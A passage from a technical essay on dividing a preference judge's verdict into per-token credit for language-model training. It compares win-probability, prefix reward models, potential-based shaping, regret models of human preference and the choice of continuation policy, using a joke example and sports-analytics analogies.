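$W$ is the only prefix score that equals $q(y)$ on every complete response and gives credits that average zero at every choice. If credits average zero at the last choice, the value just before it must be the average of the values just after it, and the same reasoning works backwards to the prompt. The judge, the comparison response and the policy therefore determine the split. A single preference label provides much less information, because it records only one draw from the judge.

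A predictable token also can't get much credit, because its credit is $1-p$ times the gap between the win probability after it and the average after the alternatives, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave it. A token with a probability of 99 percent can gain or lose at most 0.01. If the model chose the unusual setup 99 percent of the time, the setup would receive 0.002 instead of 0.1, even though the joke would be no worse.

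In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) took a model's solutions to mathematics problems and estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each step. They credited each step with the change in that chance. Most steps changed it little or not at all. In one solution they show, only the second step mattered, and after it the model always reached the correct answer.

The credits average zero only if the policy that writes the text is also the one whose completions define $W$. Suppose training turns the joke writer into a model that always picks the unusual setup and the matching ending. Measured with the old win probabilities, its credits are always 0.1 and 0.3. Their sum, 0.4, equals the increase in win rate from the old model's 50 percent to the new model's 90 percent.

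### Skill and luck

In sport, a change in win probability combines the effects of a player's actions with those of events outside the player's control. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) separate the two for reinforcement learning in general. In their example, two people choose lottery numbers and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the winner's choice deserves no credit for the prize, which came from the draw.

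To formalize this, they treat chance as a second player called nature, who picks the next state after the agent has acted. The agent's advantage $A_t$ is the expected change in value from its action. Nature's advantage $B_t$ is the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. Without discounting, the return $G$, which is the total reward, divides into

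$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t A_t + \sum_t B_t,$$

that is, an average result, plus skill, plus luck. Both kinds of advantage average zero over the choices of the player they belong to.

For a response, nearly all the luck disappears. Appending a token involves no chance, so $B_t = 0$ at every token. With a fixed comparison response, only the judge's verdict is left to chance. The winning joke's result of 1 is the sum of an average of 0.5, skill of 0.1 and 0.3, and luck of 0.1. If the comparison response is drawn at random, that draw is luck as well. Suppose the best joke always beats one of two equally likely comparisons and beats the other 80 percent of the time. Drawing the easier one raises the joke's win probability from 0.9 to 1.

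The word "skill" overstates what Pan and Schölkopf measure, which is the effect of the agent's action, whether or not any ability lay behind it. The model in the example flips coins, and it gets 0.1 whenever the first coin comes up "unusual". These effects average zero under the agent's own policy, so they can't show that the policy is good.

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected variances of the credits along a response add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the chance of success at the start. The proof is for an automatic checker that marks answers right or wrong, but the same argument works for a judge if the verdict counts as one more step. In the joke example, the total is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The setup contributes 0.01, the ending 0.05 on average, and randomness in the judge's verdict 0.19, so about three quarters of the variation in verdicts is unrelated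 to which joke the model wrote.

That is a good reason to leave out the judge's draw when possible. If we know that the best joke wins 90 percent of the time, we can divide $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ between the setup and the ending, whether or not it won this time. With only one label from one judge, we have to divide a noisier total of 0.5 or −0.5.

### Learning prefix scores from preferences

Nobody can tabulate $W$ for every prefix, but a network can learn to approximate it from ordinary preference data. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted a reward model to steer a language model during generation without changing the language model itself. A reward model trained only on complete responses may give prefixes arbitrary scores, so they trained theirs on prefixes.

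People find unfinished texts hard to compare, and most datasets contain no such comparisons. Rashid and colleagues therefore let prefixes inherit the label of the full response. If $y_w$ beat $y_l$, the first $i$ tokens of $y_w$ count as the winner over the first $i$ tokens of $y_l$, and the loss for that length is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w^{1:i}) - r(y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

As a claim about quality, this is often wrong, because the losing response may well have had the better opening. But their lemma gives the labels a more sensible meaning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$ receive scores such that

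$$\sigma\big(r(s_1) - r(s_2)\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid s_1, s_2\big).$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a response starting with $s_1$ beat a response starting with $s_2$. This is because the same two openings can occur in many comparisons, with different endings and different winners, and the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed win frequency. If jokes with the unusual setup beat the comparison joke 60 percent of the time, the score difference should be $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The learned score is thus a kind of win probability, with whoever wrote the dataset's responses as the continuation policy.

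Such scores have to be converted back into probabilities before they are used for credit, because credits computed from the raw scores don't average zero. For example, the two endings that follow the unusual setup score 2.20 and −0.85 relative to the comparison joke. Their average is 0.68, but the setup's own score is 0.41.

A flexible network also isn't enough for the lemma to hold, because one score per prefix can't always reproduce the win frequencies, even when complete responses follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose responses that start with A always score 0, those that start with B always score 2, and those that start with C score 10 or −10 with equal chance. C then beats both A and B about half the time, so all three prefixes would need the same score. But B beats A 88 percent of the time.

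The loss above also creates a problem specific to credit, because it compares only prefixes of the same length, while the lemma covers prefixes of different lengths. Adding a constant to the scores of all 20-token prefixes would leave the loss unchanged. It would not affect a model's choice among possible next tokens, which all give prefixes of equal length. But a token's credit compares a prefix with one that is a token longer, so the constant could change it.

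In a follow-up, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize the inherited labels themselves. In their dataset of three comparisons, the best response wins once, and two responses with the same opening but worse endings lose. The model learns that this opening wins one time in three and ranks it below the alternative. They consider this a defect, since the opening could have led to the best response. But this is the intended behavior for a win probability, which should be lower for an opening that writers usually follow with a worse ending.

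### How well the scores guided a model

The decoding method in the 2024 paper, called PARGS, takes the ten most probable next tokens, adds a multiple of each resulting prefix's score to the token's log-probability, and draws from the adjusted distribution. ARGS, an earlier method, does nearly the same with a reward model trained on complete responses. Controlled decoding learns its prefix scores from the language model's own completions. The comparison also included the best of ten complete responses, and two methods that retrain the language model, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. A separate reward model for complete responses scored 100 outputs per method:

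| Method | Summaries of Reddit posts | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

On summaries, PARGS did significantly better than every other method except PPO, and GPT-4 chose its summaries over those of ARGS 73 percent of the time. Part of its lead over ARGS came from drawing tokens at random, since a version that always took the top token, as ARGS does, scored 2.06. In dialogue, PARGS did significantly better only than generation without guidance.

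Later tests were less favorable. When Rashid and colleagues repeated the summary task with a different language model, PARGS scored 1.56 and ARGS 1.46, a difference well within the error. On grammar correction, *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (Wu, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.96 for PARGS and 3.02 for the unguided model. FaRMA, the method from the follow-up paper, which values a prefix by its best possible continuation, reached 3.53. So prefix training helped clearly on one task and little or not at all on others. These experiments tested whether the scores can be used to pick good next tokens, which is possible even if the scores divide a verdict incorrectly.

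### Where the analogy with sport holds

The arithmetic of win probability added applies exactly to a response. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) computes win probabilities in cricket by working backwards from the end of the match, so the average over the possible results of the next ball always equals the current value. The same is true of the next token in a response. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) shows that with correct win probabilities, the eventual loser reaches 90 percent at some point in about 11 percent of games, provided neither team started above that. For text, 11 percent is an upper limit, because tokens can move the win probability in jumps. A response that fails after reaching 0.9 is therefore not evidence that the 0.9 was wrong.

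Unlike in a team game, the policy alone produces each token, so the credit for a token doesn't need to be divided among several players. The comparison response also doesn't change based on what the model writes, whereas a basketball defense adjusts as the ball moves.

Text also has an advantage over sports, because a language model can restart from any prefix as often as one likes. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this is rare in reinforcement learning. In baseball, Mills and Mills could not repeat Bobby Thomson's at-bat with the same pitcher and crowd, so they had to simulate average players.

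In practice, the restart is slightly inexact. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, found that feeding a prefix back in as text doesn't quite restore the model's internal state, because rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations. At closely contested tokens, re-feeding the prefix changed whether the estimated credit was positive, zero or negative in 34 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent when Matteson repeated a run from the saved state. With software whose rounding doesn't depend on the grouping, every restart gave identical results.

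The largest difference is that a baseball game ends with a result everyone agrees on, while a finished joke still has a win probability of, say, 0.9 or 0.3. The remaining uncertainty may come from one reader's indecision or from a lasting disagreement between readers. Wu and colleagues warn that their reward model may reflect the preferences of the particular people who labeled its data. An unusual setup might raise the win probability by 0.3 for half the readers and lower it by 0.1 for the other half. Its credit would then be the average, 0.1, which is wrong for both groups.

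## Do preferences between whole responses determine a single split?

Win probability added gives the best joke's setup 0.1 and its ending 0.3. Those numbers depend on an assumption about how the writer finishes a joke, which can't be tested by having a judge compare complete jokes. Infinitely many other splits would agree equally well with every comparison the judge will ever make. But whether a split exists at all depends on what kind of credit one wants.

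### Credit with and without context

If a token's credit may depend on everything before it, a split always exists, as the comma count showed.

A stricter kind of credit gives each part a fixed worth, whatever surrounds it. For the joke, this means finding worths $u$ for the two setups and $e$ for the two endings such that

$$u_{\text{unusual}} + e_{\text{matching}} = 0.9, \qquad u_{\text{plain}} + e_{\text{plain}} = 0.5,$$
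$$u_{\text{unusual}} + e_{\text{plain}} = 0.3, \qquad u_{\text{plain}} + e_{\text{matching}} = 0.3.$$

The two equations in the top row add up to 1.4, and the two in the bottom row add up to 0.6. But both sums contain the same four worths, so no solution exists. The difference between the sums, $0.9 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, is the interaction between setup and ending. An exact split into fixed worths requires the interaction to be zero for every pair of setups and every pair of endings.

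An approximate split fits poorly here. The fixed worths with the best least-squares fit predict win probabilities of 0.7 for the best joke, 0.5 for each mixed joke and 0.3 for the plain one. They rank the plain joke last, although it comes second, and they explain only a third of the variation among the four actual probabilities.

A change of scale can sometimes remove an interaction. If four combinations score 1, 2, 2 and 4, the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$, but taking logarithms removes it. The joke's interaction is about 3.9 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and it stays positive under any increasing rescaling. This is because the best joke and the plain joke both score higher than either mixed joke, so their scores always add up to more than those of the two mixed jokes. Credit for a text like this therefore has to depend on context.

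### One free number for every prefix

Moving 0.5 of credit from each joke's ending to its setup leaves every joke's total the same. In the best joke, the setup's credit becomes 0.6 and the ending's becomes −0.2, which still add up to 0.4. Since no total changes, no preference between jokes changes either. The amount moved could be any number $c$, and it could differ between the two setups. In a longer response, we can move credit across every boundary between tokens, which leaves one free number for each unfinished prefix. More labels can't determine the split, because they depend only on the totals.

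Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding theorem for reward models. A reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses can assign any score to a prefix. In their extreme example, the model returns zero for every prefix and the correct score for every full response. If developers used this model to steer generation token by token, it would have no influence until the last token.

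The theorem describes what the data permit, but a real network may behave better. Networks tend to give similar texts similar scores, so a summary that lacks only its last word will probably score about the same as the finished one. ARGS relies on scores of unfinished text, and it improved summaries considerably.

### Bonuses that don't change the best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers came across the same freedom when they tried to speed up learning. A learner that gets a reward only at the end may take a long time to find it, so designers add bonuses for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. Careless bonuses can lead the learner away from its task. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for a plain setup would raise the plain joke's total to 1.0, above the best joke's 0.9.

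In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, restate the result. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states where the task has ended. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner receives the extra reward

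$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. Adding such rewards never changes which policies are best, in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some environment.

When $\gamma = 1$, the bonuses telescope to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt $x$, so they can't change the ranking. The bonus of 0.5 for a plain setup has no effect on the ranking if every ending that follows it gets a penalty of 0.5.

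Win probability added is an example of shaping that starts with a reward of $q(y)$ at the last token and uses $W$ as the potential of every unfinished prefix. But the number of commas in a prefix could also serve as its potential, so leaving the best policy unchanged is a very weak requirement for credit.

### How much unlimited data would reveal

Skalse and colleagues also ask what a learner could infer about the reward for each step from unlimited data. They assume that one true reward exists and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons of complete runs then determine the reward up to potential-based shaping, except at steps that never occur. Their theorem requires the potential to be equal at all starting points, but this restriction no longer applies when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, as they usually do in language model data.

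Skalse and colleagues show that a learner who sees the exact numerical score of every complete run faces essentially the same ambiguity, so the ambiguity doesn't come from how little information a preference contains. The judges' inconsistency is useful, because a learner can infer the size of the gap between two responses' scores from how often one beats the other. If the judges never made mistakes, the learner could infer only which response scored higher.

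Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, a data source is good enough for a purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer. By this standard, comparisons of complete runs are good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, but not for finding out how much the setup contributed to a joke.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a related conclusion for finite data. They fit a reward for every step to data that contain only total rewards or preferences between complete runs. The fitted rewards can be badly wrong at individual steps and still predict how well other policies will do, as long as the errors cancel within a run. They therefore argue that feedback on outcomes is not fundamentally harder to learn from than feedback on steps. Their guarantee is strongest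 when many runs pass through the same states. It is much weaker for tokens, as they acknowledge, because each state is the whole text so far, and two responses share no states after they diverge.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparing all possible fragments would remove the ambiguity, because the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. But the proof relies on some odd comparisons, such as a single step against nothing. A labeler would have to choose between the word "not" after "Clearly" and no word, and it's hard to say what the answer would mean.

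### Conditions that select one split

Getting a single split from comparisons of complete responses requires a condition that the comparisons don't supply. The table shows the splits that three such conditions produce for the four jokes. Each cell lists the setup's credit, then the ending's.

| Joke | All credit at the end | Zero average under the coin-flipping writer | Best possible completion |
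|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual setup, matching ending | 0, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0, 0 |
| Plain setup, plain ending | 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.1 | −0.4, 0 |
| Unusual setup, plain ending | 0, −0.2 | 0.1, −0.3 | 0, −0.6 |
| Plain setup, matching ending | 0, −0.2 | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.4, −0.2 |

In every column, the best joke's total is 0.4 higher than the plain joke's and 0.6 higher than either mixed joke's. All three columns therefore fit the judge's preferences equally well, even though the unusual setup gets 0.1 in one column and 0 in the others.

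Putting all the credit on the last token requires no assumption about which policy finishes the response, and PPO usually receives its reward this way. But this hardly divides the credit, since the full stop at the end of a long argument would get credit for the whole argument.

Requiring credits to average zero selects one split for each policy, as the uniqueness argument for $W$ showed, but leaves the choice of policy open. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a reward for individual steps, because maximizing it leads to the same best policy as maximizing the reward for the whole response. As with the retrained joke writer, the credits add up, on average, to the new policy's improvement over the old one, whichever old policy they were computed from. We therefore can't tell from a good training result which policy's completions were the right ones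 to use.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step with the value after it, instead of the change in value, can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the joke writer adds the matching ending only one time in ten. The win probability is then 0.36 after the unusual setup and 0.48 after the plain one. Suppose also that each setup has five tokens, the first of which determines which setup it is, and each ending has one. The total reward is then $5 \times 0.36 + 0.9 = 2.7$ for the best joke and $5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 = 2.9$ for the plain joke. The worse joke gets more reward because the value of the setup is counted five times.

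The third column comes from the 2025 follow-up by Rashid and colleagues, who value a prefix by the best response that could still follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a V(s, a).$$

The bare prompt and the unusual setup are both worth 0.9, since the best joke is still possible after either, while the plain setup is worth 0.5. No token can earn positive credit under this rule, because a token can at most preserve the best achievable score. The credits measure only how much each token lowered that score.

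Rashid and colleagues defend the rule with an example. One opening leads with equal probability to a response that scores 6 or one that scores −6, and another always leads to a score of 4. Averaging over completions favors the second opening, 4 to 0, although only the first can lead to the best response. They also object in principle to scoring prefixes with completions from the model that training is meant to improve. The objection is fair if the improved model will reliably produce the response that scores 6, but a model that keeps choosing at random would score higher on average with the second opening.

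The way they train their network, FaRMA, makes it plain where the prefix scores come from. Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of full responses and a penalty,

$$\tfrac12\big[V(s) - \max_a V(s,a)\big]^2,$$

which pulls each prefix's score toward that of its best one-token extension. The penalty uses no preference labels. People's preferences set the scores of complete responses, and the added condition carries those scores back to the prefixes.

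In the paper's tests, summaries from FaRMA, which uses the best completions, received an average reward of 2.05, against 1.15 for controlled decoding, which uses average completions. In dialogue, the figures were 1.80 and 1.24. The two methods' networks also work differently, so the gaps can't be attributed to the choice between best and average completions alone.

Fairness axioms can also constrain the split, for example by requiring that two parts with identical effects get equal credit. Such axioms lead to the Shapley value, which averages a part's marginal contribution over all orders of adding the parts. Computing it requires scores for responses with parts missing.

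### What do people judge?

Perhaps people's own judgments could supply the missing condition if researchers asked them to compare fragments. Researchers would then need to know what people base those comparisons on. Most methods assume that people add up the rewards within each fragment, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example task, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but most people would surely prefer the steps toward the goal.

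They propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible behavior. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a fragment $\sigma$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best total reward still achievable from a state. Two steps toward the goal have a regret of 0. Two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has spent two steps and now needs two more to get back. The probability of preferring one fragment to another is then the logistic function of the difference in regret.

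To test the idea, the researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge short drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to a drive's score, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these rules as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of drives. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

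| Model of the preferences | Average loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50 percent every time | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A lower loss means better predictions. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 57 percent for the participants' actual choices under the regret model and 54 percent under partial return, so neither model described people very well. Separately, Knox and colleagues compared pairs with the same difference in partial return and found that people still favored drives that improved the van's position.

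The choice of model also affected learning. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always succeeded, but partial return did so only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its performance. Without that batch, it did worse than driving at random.

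One problem with partial return is that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect a comparison between two fragments with the same number of steps. Yet if the constant turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In text, such a constant would similarly reward a model for continuing to write. Comparisons of complete responses with different lengths would reveal the constant, because it would add more to the longer response's total.

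The two theories of preference make identical predictions for complete responses. Both responses start from the same prompt, appending a token is deterministic, and no reward comes after a response ends. In the formula for regret, $V^*(s_0)$ is therefore the same for both responses and $V^*(s_n)$ is zero, so their regrets differ only by the difference in total reward. The usual preference data for language models therefore cannot show which theory is right.

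When people compare fragments, the split depends on the theory of how they form preferences. A reader who compares two half-finished proofs probably considers where each is heading. If so, the labels already include a judgment about the likely ending, and credit learned from them would resemble the best-completion column more than a grade for each step on its own. Instructions may also affect what people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is about getting people to follow a chosen model when they state preferences. This would make their labels easier to interpret, but part of the resulting split would then come from the instructions.

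### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that if people judge by regret but the learning algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm learns an estimate of the optimal advantage, which is the change in $V^*$ that an action causes, including any reward it earns. An agent that treats this advantage as a reward and maximizes its sum still behaves optimally, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have less. Using the advantage as the reward is equivalent to shaping the true reward with $V^*$ as the potential, a choice that Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out because it makes learning especially easy.

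Estimation errors are more of a problem. If the best available action has an estimated advantage slightly above zero in some states, an agent that treats estimated advantages as reward may collect reward forever by looping. If every loop loses reward, it will hurry to finish even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 experiments in 90 small grid worlds, comparing this agent with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, whether any loop gained reward correctly predicted which agent would do better.

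A response can't loop in this sense, since every token creates a new prefix. But if the best next token usually had a small positive credit, a model could still get more total credit by writing a longer response. Directly choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change which one is highest.

Knox and colleagues apply their argument to whole chatbot replies. Developers typically optimize each reply as though the conversation ended there, which seems odd if the reply's score covers only that turn. If labelers judge by regret, the score already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the reply with the highest score is correct. They take no position on how to divide that score among the reply's tokens.

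### Preferences that run in a circle

All these results assume that a single underlying score explains people's preferences. That assumption can fail even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three readers rank responses A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three readers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

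No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. If developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to it anyway, the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred. That leaves no difference in score to explain, even though the readers clearly have preferences.

Win probability added still works, because it requires only the chance of beating a stated opponent. Suppose A and B share an opening and C has a different one. The model chooses each opening half the time, and after the shared opening it writes A or B with equal probability. When a reader chosen at random compares the result with B, A wins 2/3 of the time, C wins 1/3, and another copy of B wins 1/2. The shared opening therefore has a win probability of $(2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 7/12$. The prompt's win probability is 11/24, so the opening's credit is the difference, 1/8.

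| Comparison response | A wins | B wins | C wins | Credit for the opening of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/8 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | +1/8 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Each equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The split exists in every row, and its credits average zero as they should. But the same opening helps against B, hurts against A and makes no difference against C. Against a mix of opponents, its credit is the average of these three numbers, weighted by how often each opponent appears. Changing the mix can therefore give the opening any credit between −1/8 and +1/8, even if the responses and the readers' opinions stay the same.

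## Whose continuation should decide what a prefix is worth?

Changing the policy that finishes a response can change the credit its tokens get as much as changing the comparison response does. Suppose the joke writer still flips a coin to choose the setup, and another to choose the ending after a plain setup. But after an unusual setup, a skilled writer adds the matching ending 90 percent of the time, and a clumsy writer only 10 percent of the time. The unusual setup is then worth $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ for the skilled writer and 0.36 for the clumsy one. The plain setup is worth 0.4 for both.

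| Chance of a matching ending after the unusual setup | Value of the prompt | Value after the unusual setup | Credit for the setup | Credit for the matching ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

All three rows describe the same joke, word for word, and it wins 90 percent of the time in each. The setup's credit turns negative when the writer finds the matching ending less than one time in six, because a plain setup would then be more likely to win. The total credit to be divided also shrinks from 0.52 to 0.28, because the skilled writer was expected to win more often from the start. Zhang therefore treats credits computed with different continuation policies as different quantities.

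### The average team in expected points

Sports analysts usually choose an average team or player as the finisher. Romer, for example, meant his expected points to apply to "evenly matched, average NFL teams". Analysts get such values by leaving team quality out of their models.

This doesn't work, because a model fitted to all plays describes the team running a randomly chosen play, and that team is better than the average team. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (Brill, Yee and colleagues, 2024) shows this with 491,993 plays from 2010 to 2022. It calls a team good if bookmakers favored it by more than three points before the game, and bad if it was an underdog by more than three. Good teams ran 32 percent of the plays and bad teams 26 percent, and good teams scored 0.7 more points per drive.

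The figures suggest the overall bias is small. If evenly matched teams score halfway between good and bad ones, the imbalance raises the average value by only about $0.06 \times 0.35 \approx 0.02$ points. Since a play's credit is the difference between two values, a bias that is the same everywhere cancels out. But if good teams run a growing share of the plays as the ball nears the end zone, the values rise too steeply along the field, and every gain of a few yards gets slightly too much credit.

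Brill and colleagues correct for this by giving the model the point spread as an input, then setting it to zero when they calculate expected points. They also weight each play by the inverse of the number of plays in its drive, so every drive counts equally. Because possession alternates between the teams, this keeps the long drives of good teams from dominating. The drawback of the extra input is that the model has more to learn from the same data. At some positions, it gave a team favored by eight points slightly higher expected points than one favored by ten.

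Soccer's expected goals, the estimated chance that a shot goes in, have the same problem. Analysts often measure a player's finishing by subtracting expected goals from actual goals, which assumes that the model describes an average player. But Davis and Robberechts (2024) point out in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* that good finishers take more shots, so their shots are overrepresented in the data. To correct this, they adjusted a standard model separately for nine groups of players, defined by position and how often they shoot.

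Lionel Messi scored 375 goals from 1,862 open-play shots in their data. The number he should have scored depends on who else might have taken the shots:

| Player assumed to take Messi's shots | Expected goals | Messi's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| Attacker who shoots often | 274.3 | 100.7 |
| Mix of the nine groups, weighted by number of players | 225.0 | 150.0 |

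The surplus in the last row is more than 17 percent above the standard one. But the correction hardly changed the ranking of players in a Premier League season, so it affects the size of the credit more than the order of the players. Davis and Robberechts also note that the two uses of such a model conflict. The standard version may predict the observed shots better precisely because it reflects the players who took them.

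### One value model for several writers

A value model for text has the same problem if developers fit it to responses from several policies and then treat its output as describing a single policy. Suppose half the jokes in a dataset come from the skilled writer, who now opens with the unusual setup 75 percent of the time, and half from the clumsy writer, who does so 25 percent of the time. The skilled writer then accounts for three quarters of the unusual setups. A value model whose input doesn't identify the writer will learn a value of $0.75 \times 0.84 + 0.25 \times 0.36 = 0.72$ for that setup.

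| Jokes used to fit the value model | Value of the prompt | Value after the unusual setup | Credit for the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled writer's | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Clumsy writer's | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The setup gets more credit when the model is trained on the mixed data than when it is trained on either writer's data alone. This is because an unusual setup is evidence that the skilled writer is at work, which raises the predicted score. The value of 0.72 is exactly right as a prediction about a joke drawn from the dataset, and wrong only as a measure of what the setup does for a particular writer. The prefix scores that Rashid and colleagues learned from preference data can be misread in the same way, because their continuation policy is whoever wrote the responses.

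*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found this kind of error in process reward models by comparing their scores with how often particular language models went on to solve the problem. The scores were consistently too high because process reward models estimate success without considering which model will continue. The error was largest for weaker models and hard competition problems, so it depends on the mix of prompts as well as the mix of models. Calibrating the scores brought the average error close to zero.

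### Choosing the finisher

The obvious candidate is the current policy, the model that wrote the response. Its completions show how each token changed that model's own chances. But credit from the current policy can't point training in a new direction, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rewarding Progress*. They give each step the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t).$$

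The action value $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$ is the current policy's chance of success after taking step $a_t$. The second term is the step's advantage under another policy $\mu$, called the prover, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. If the prover is the current policy, the two terms differ only by a scale factor and a quantity that depends on the prefix alone. By the baseline identity, the average update then has the same direction as it would without the second term. A model that almost never solves a problem also provides little information, because its chance of success is close to zero after every step.

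With a frozen reference model, the credit for a given text stays the same throughout training, so developers need to fit a value network only once. But the credit can become outdated. If the clumsy joke writer is the reference, the unusual setup keeps its credit of −0.02 even after the model in training has learned to follow it with the matching ending.

An ideal finisher never becomes outdated, but it may be useless for mathematics. If only the final answer counts, an ideal finisher can respond to any mistake by writing that the last step was wrong and starting again. Every unfinished prefix is then worth 1, and no step before the answer changes that value. This doesn't happen with the joke, because the judge also reads the setup, and the finisher can't take back a plain one.

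Setlur and colleagues look for provers between these extremes. One family writes $K$ completions and succeeds if any of them is correct. If the current policy succeeds with probability $p$, the prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $K = 1$ it is the current policy, and as $K$ grows it approaches the ideal finisher. Whether a larger $K$ makes two steps easier to tell apart depends on how hard the problem is:

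| Policy's chance after the worse and the better step | Gap with $K = 1$ | Gap with $K = 4$ | Gap with $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

On the harder problem, the prover's success rates after the two steps differ most when it gets 32 attempts. On the easier one, it almost always succeeds after either step, so the difference disappears.

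Their theory also requires that the prover's credits not conflict too much with the policy's own. If the skilled joke writer is the prover for the clumsy one, the unusual setup gets a credit of 0.22, even though the clumsy writer wins 36 percent of the time with it and 40 percent with a plain setup. Following the prover's credit would make the jokes worse at first. It might still help later, because a writer who avoids unusual setups never practices the endings that go with them.

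Setlur and colleagues used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and trained networks, called process advantage verifiers, to predict the provers' credits. The networks guided a beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. This was over 8 percent more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking the one a reward model scored highest, and it needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation for the same accuracy. Those two methods differ in both how they search and how they score solutions, but beam search guided by the prover's credits was also about eight times more efficient than beam search guided only by the policy's own chances of success.

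For the smallest model, a prover that used four attempts worked better than one that used two or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. So a prover's usefulness doesn't depend only on its strength. In training, too, the smallest model was the best prover for both models tested, even though they soon surpassed it.

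### Why any policy's advantage can serve as a reward

These results seem to conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues that any policy's advantage can serve as a reward for individual steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, and let $J_{A^{\mu}}(\pi)$ be its expected total if every step is rewarded with its advantage under $\mu$. Then

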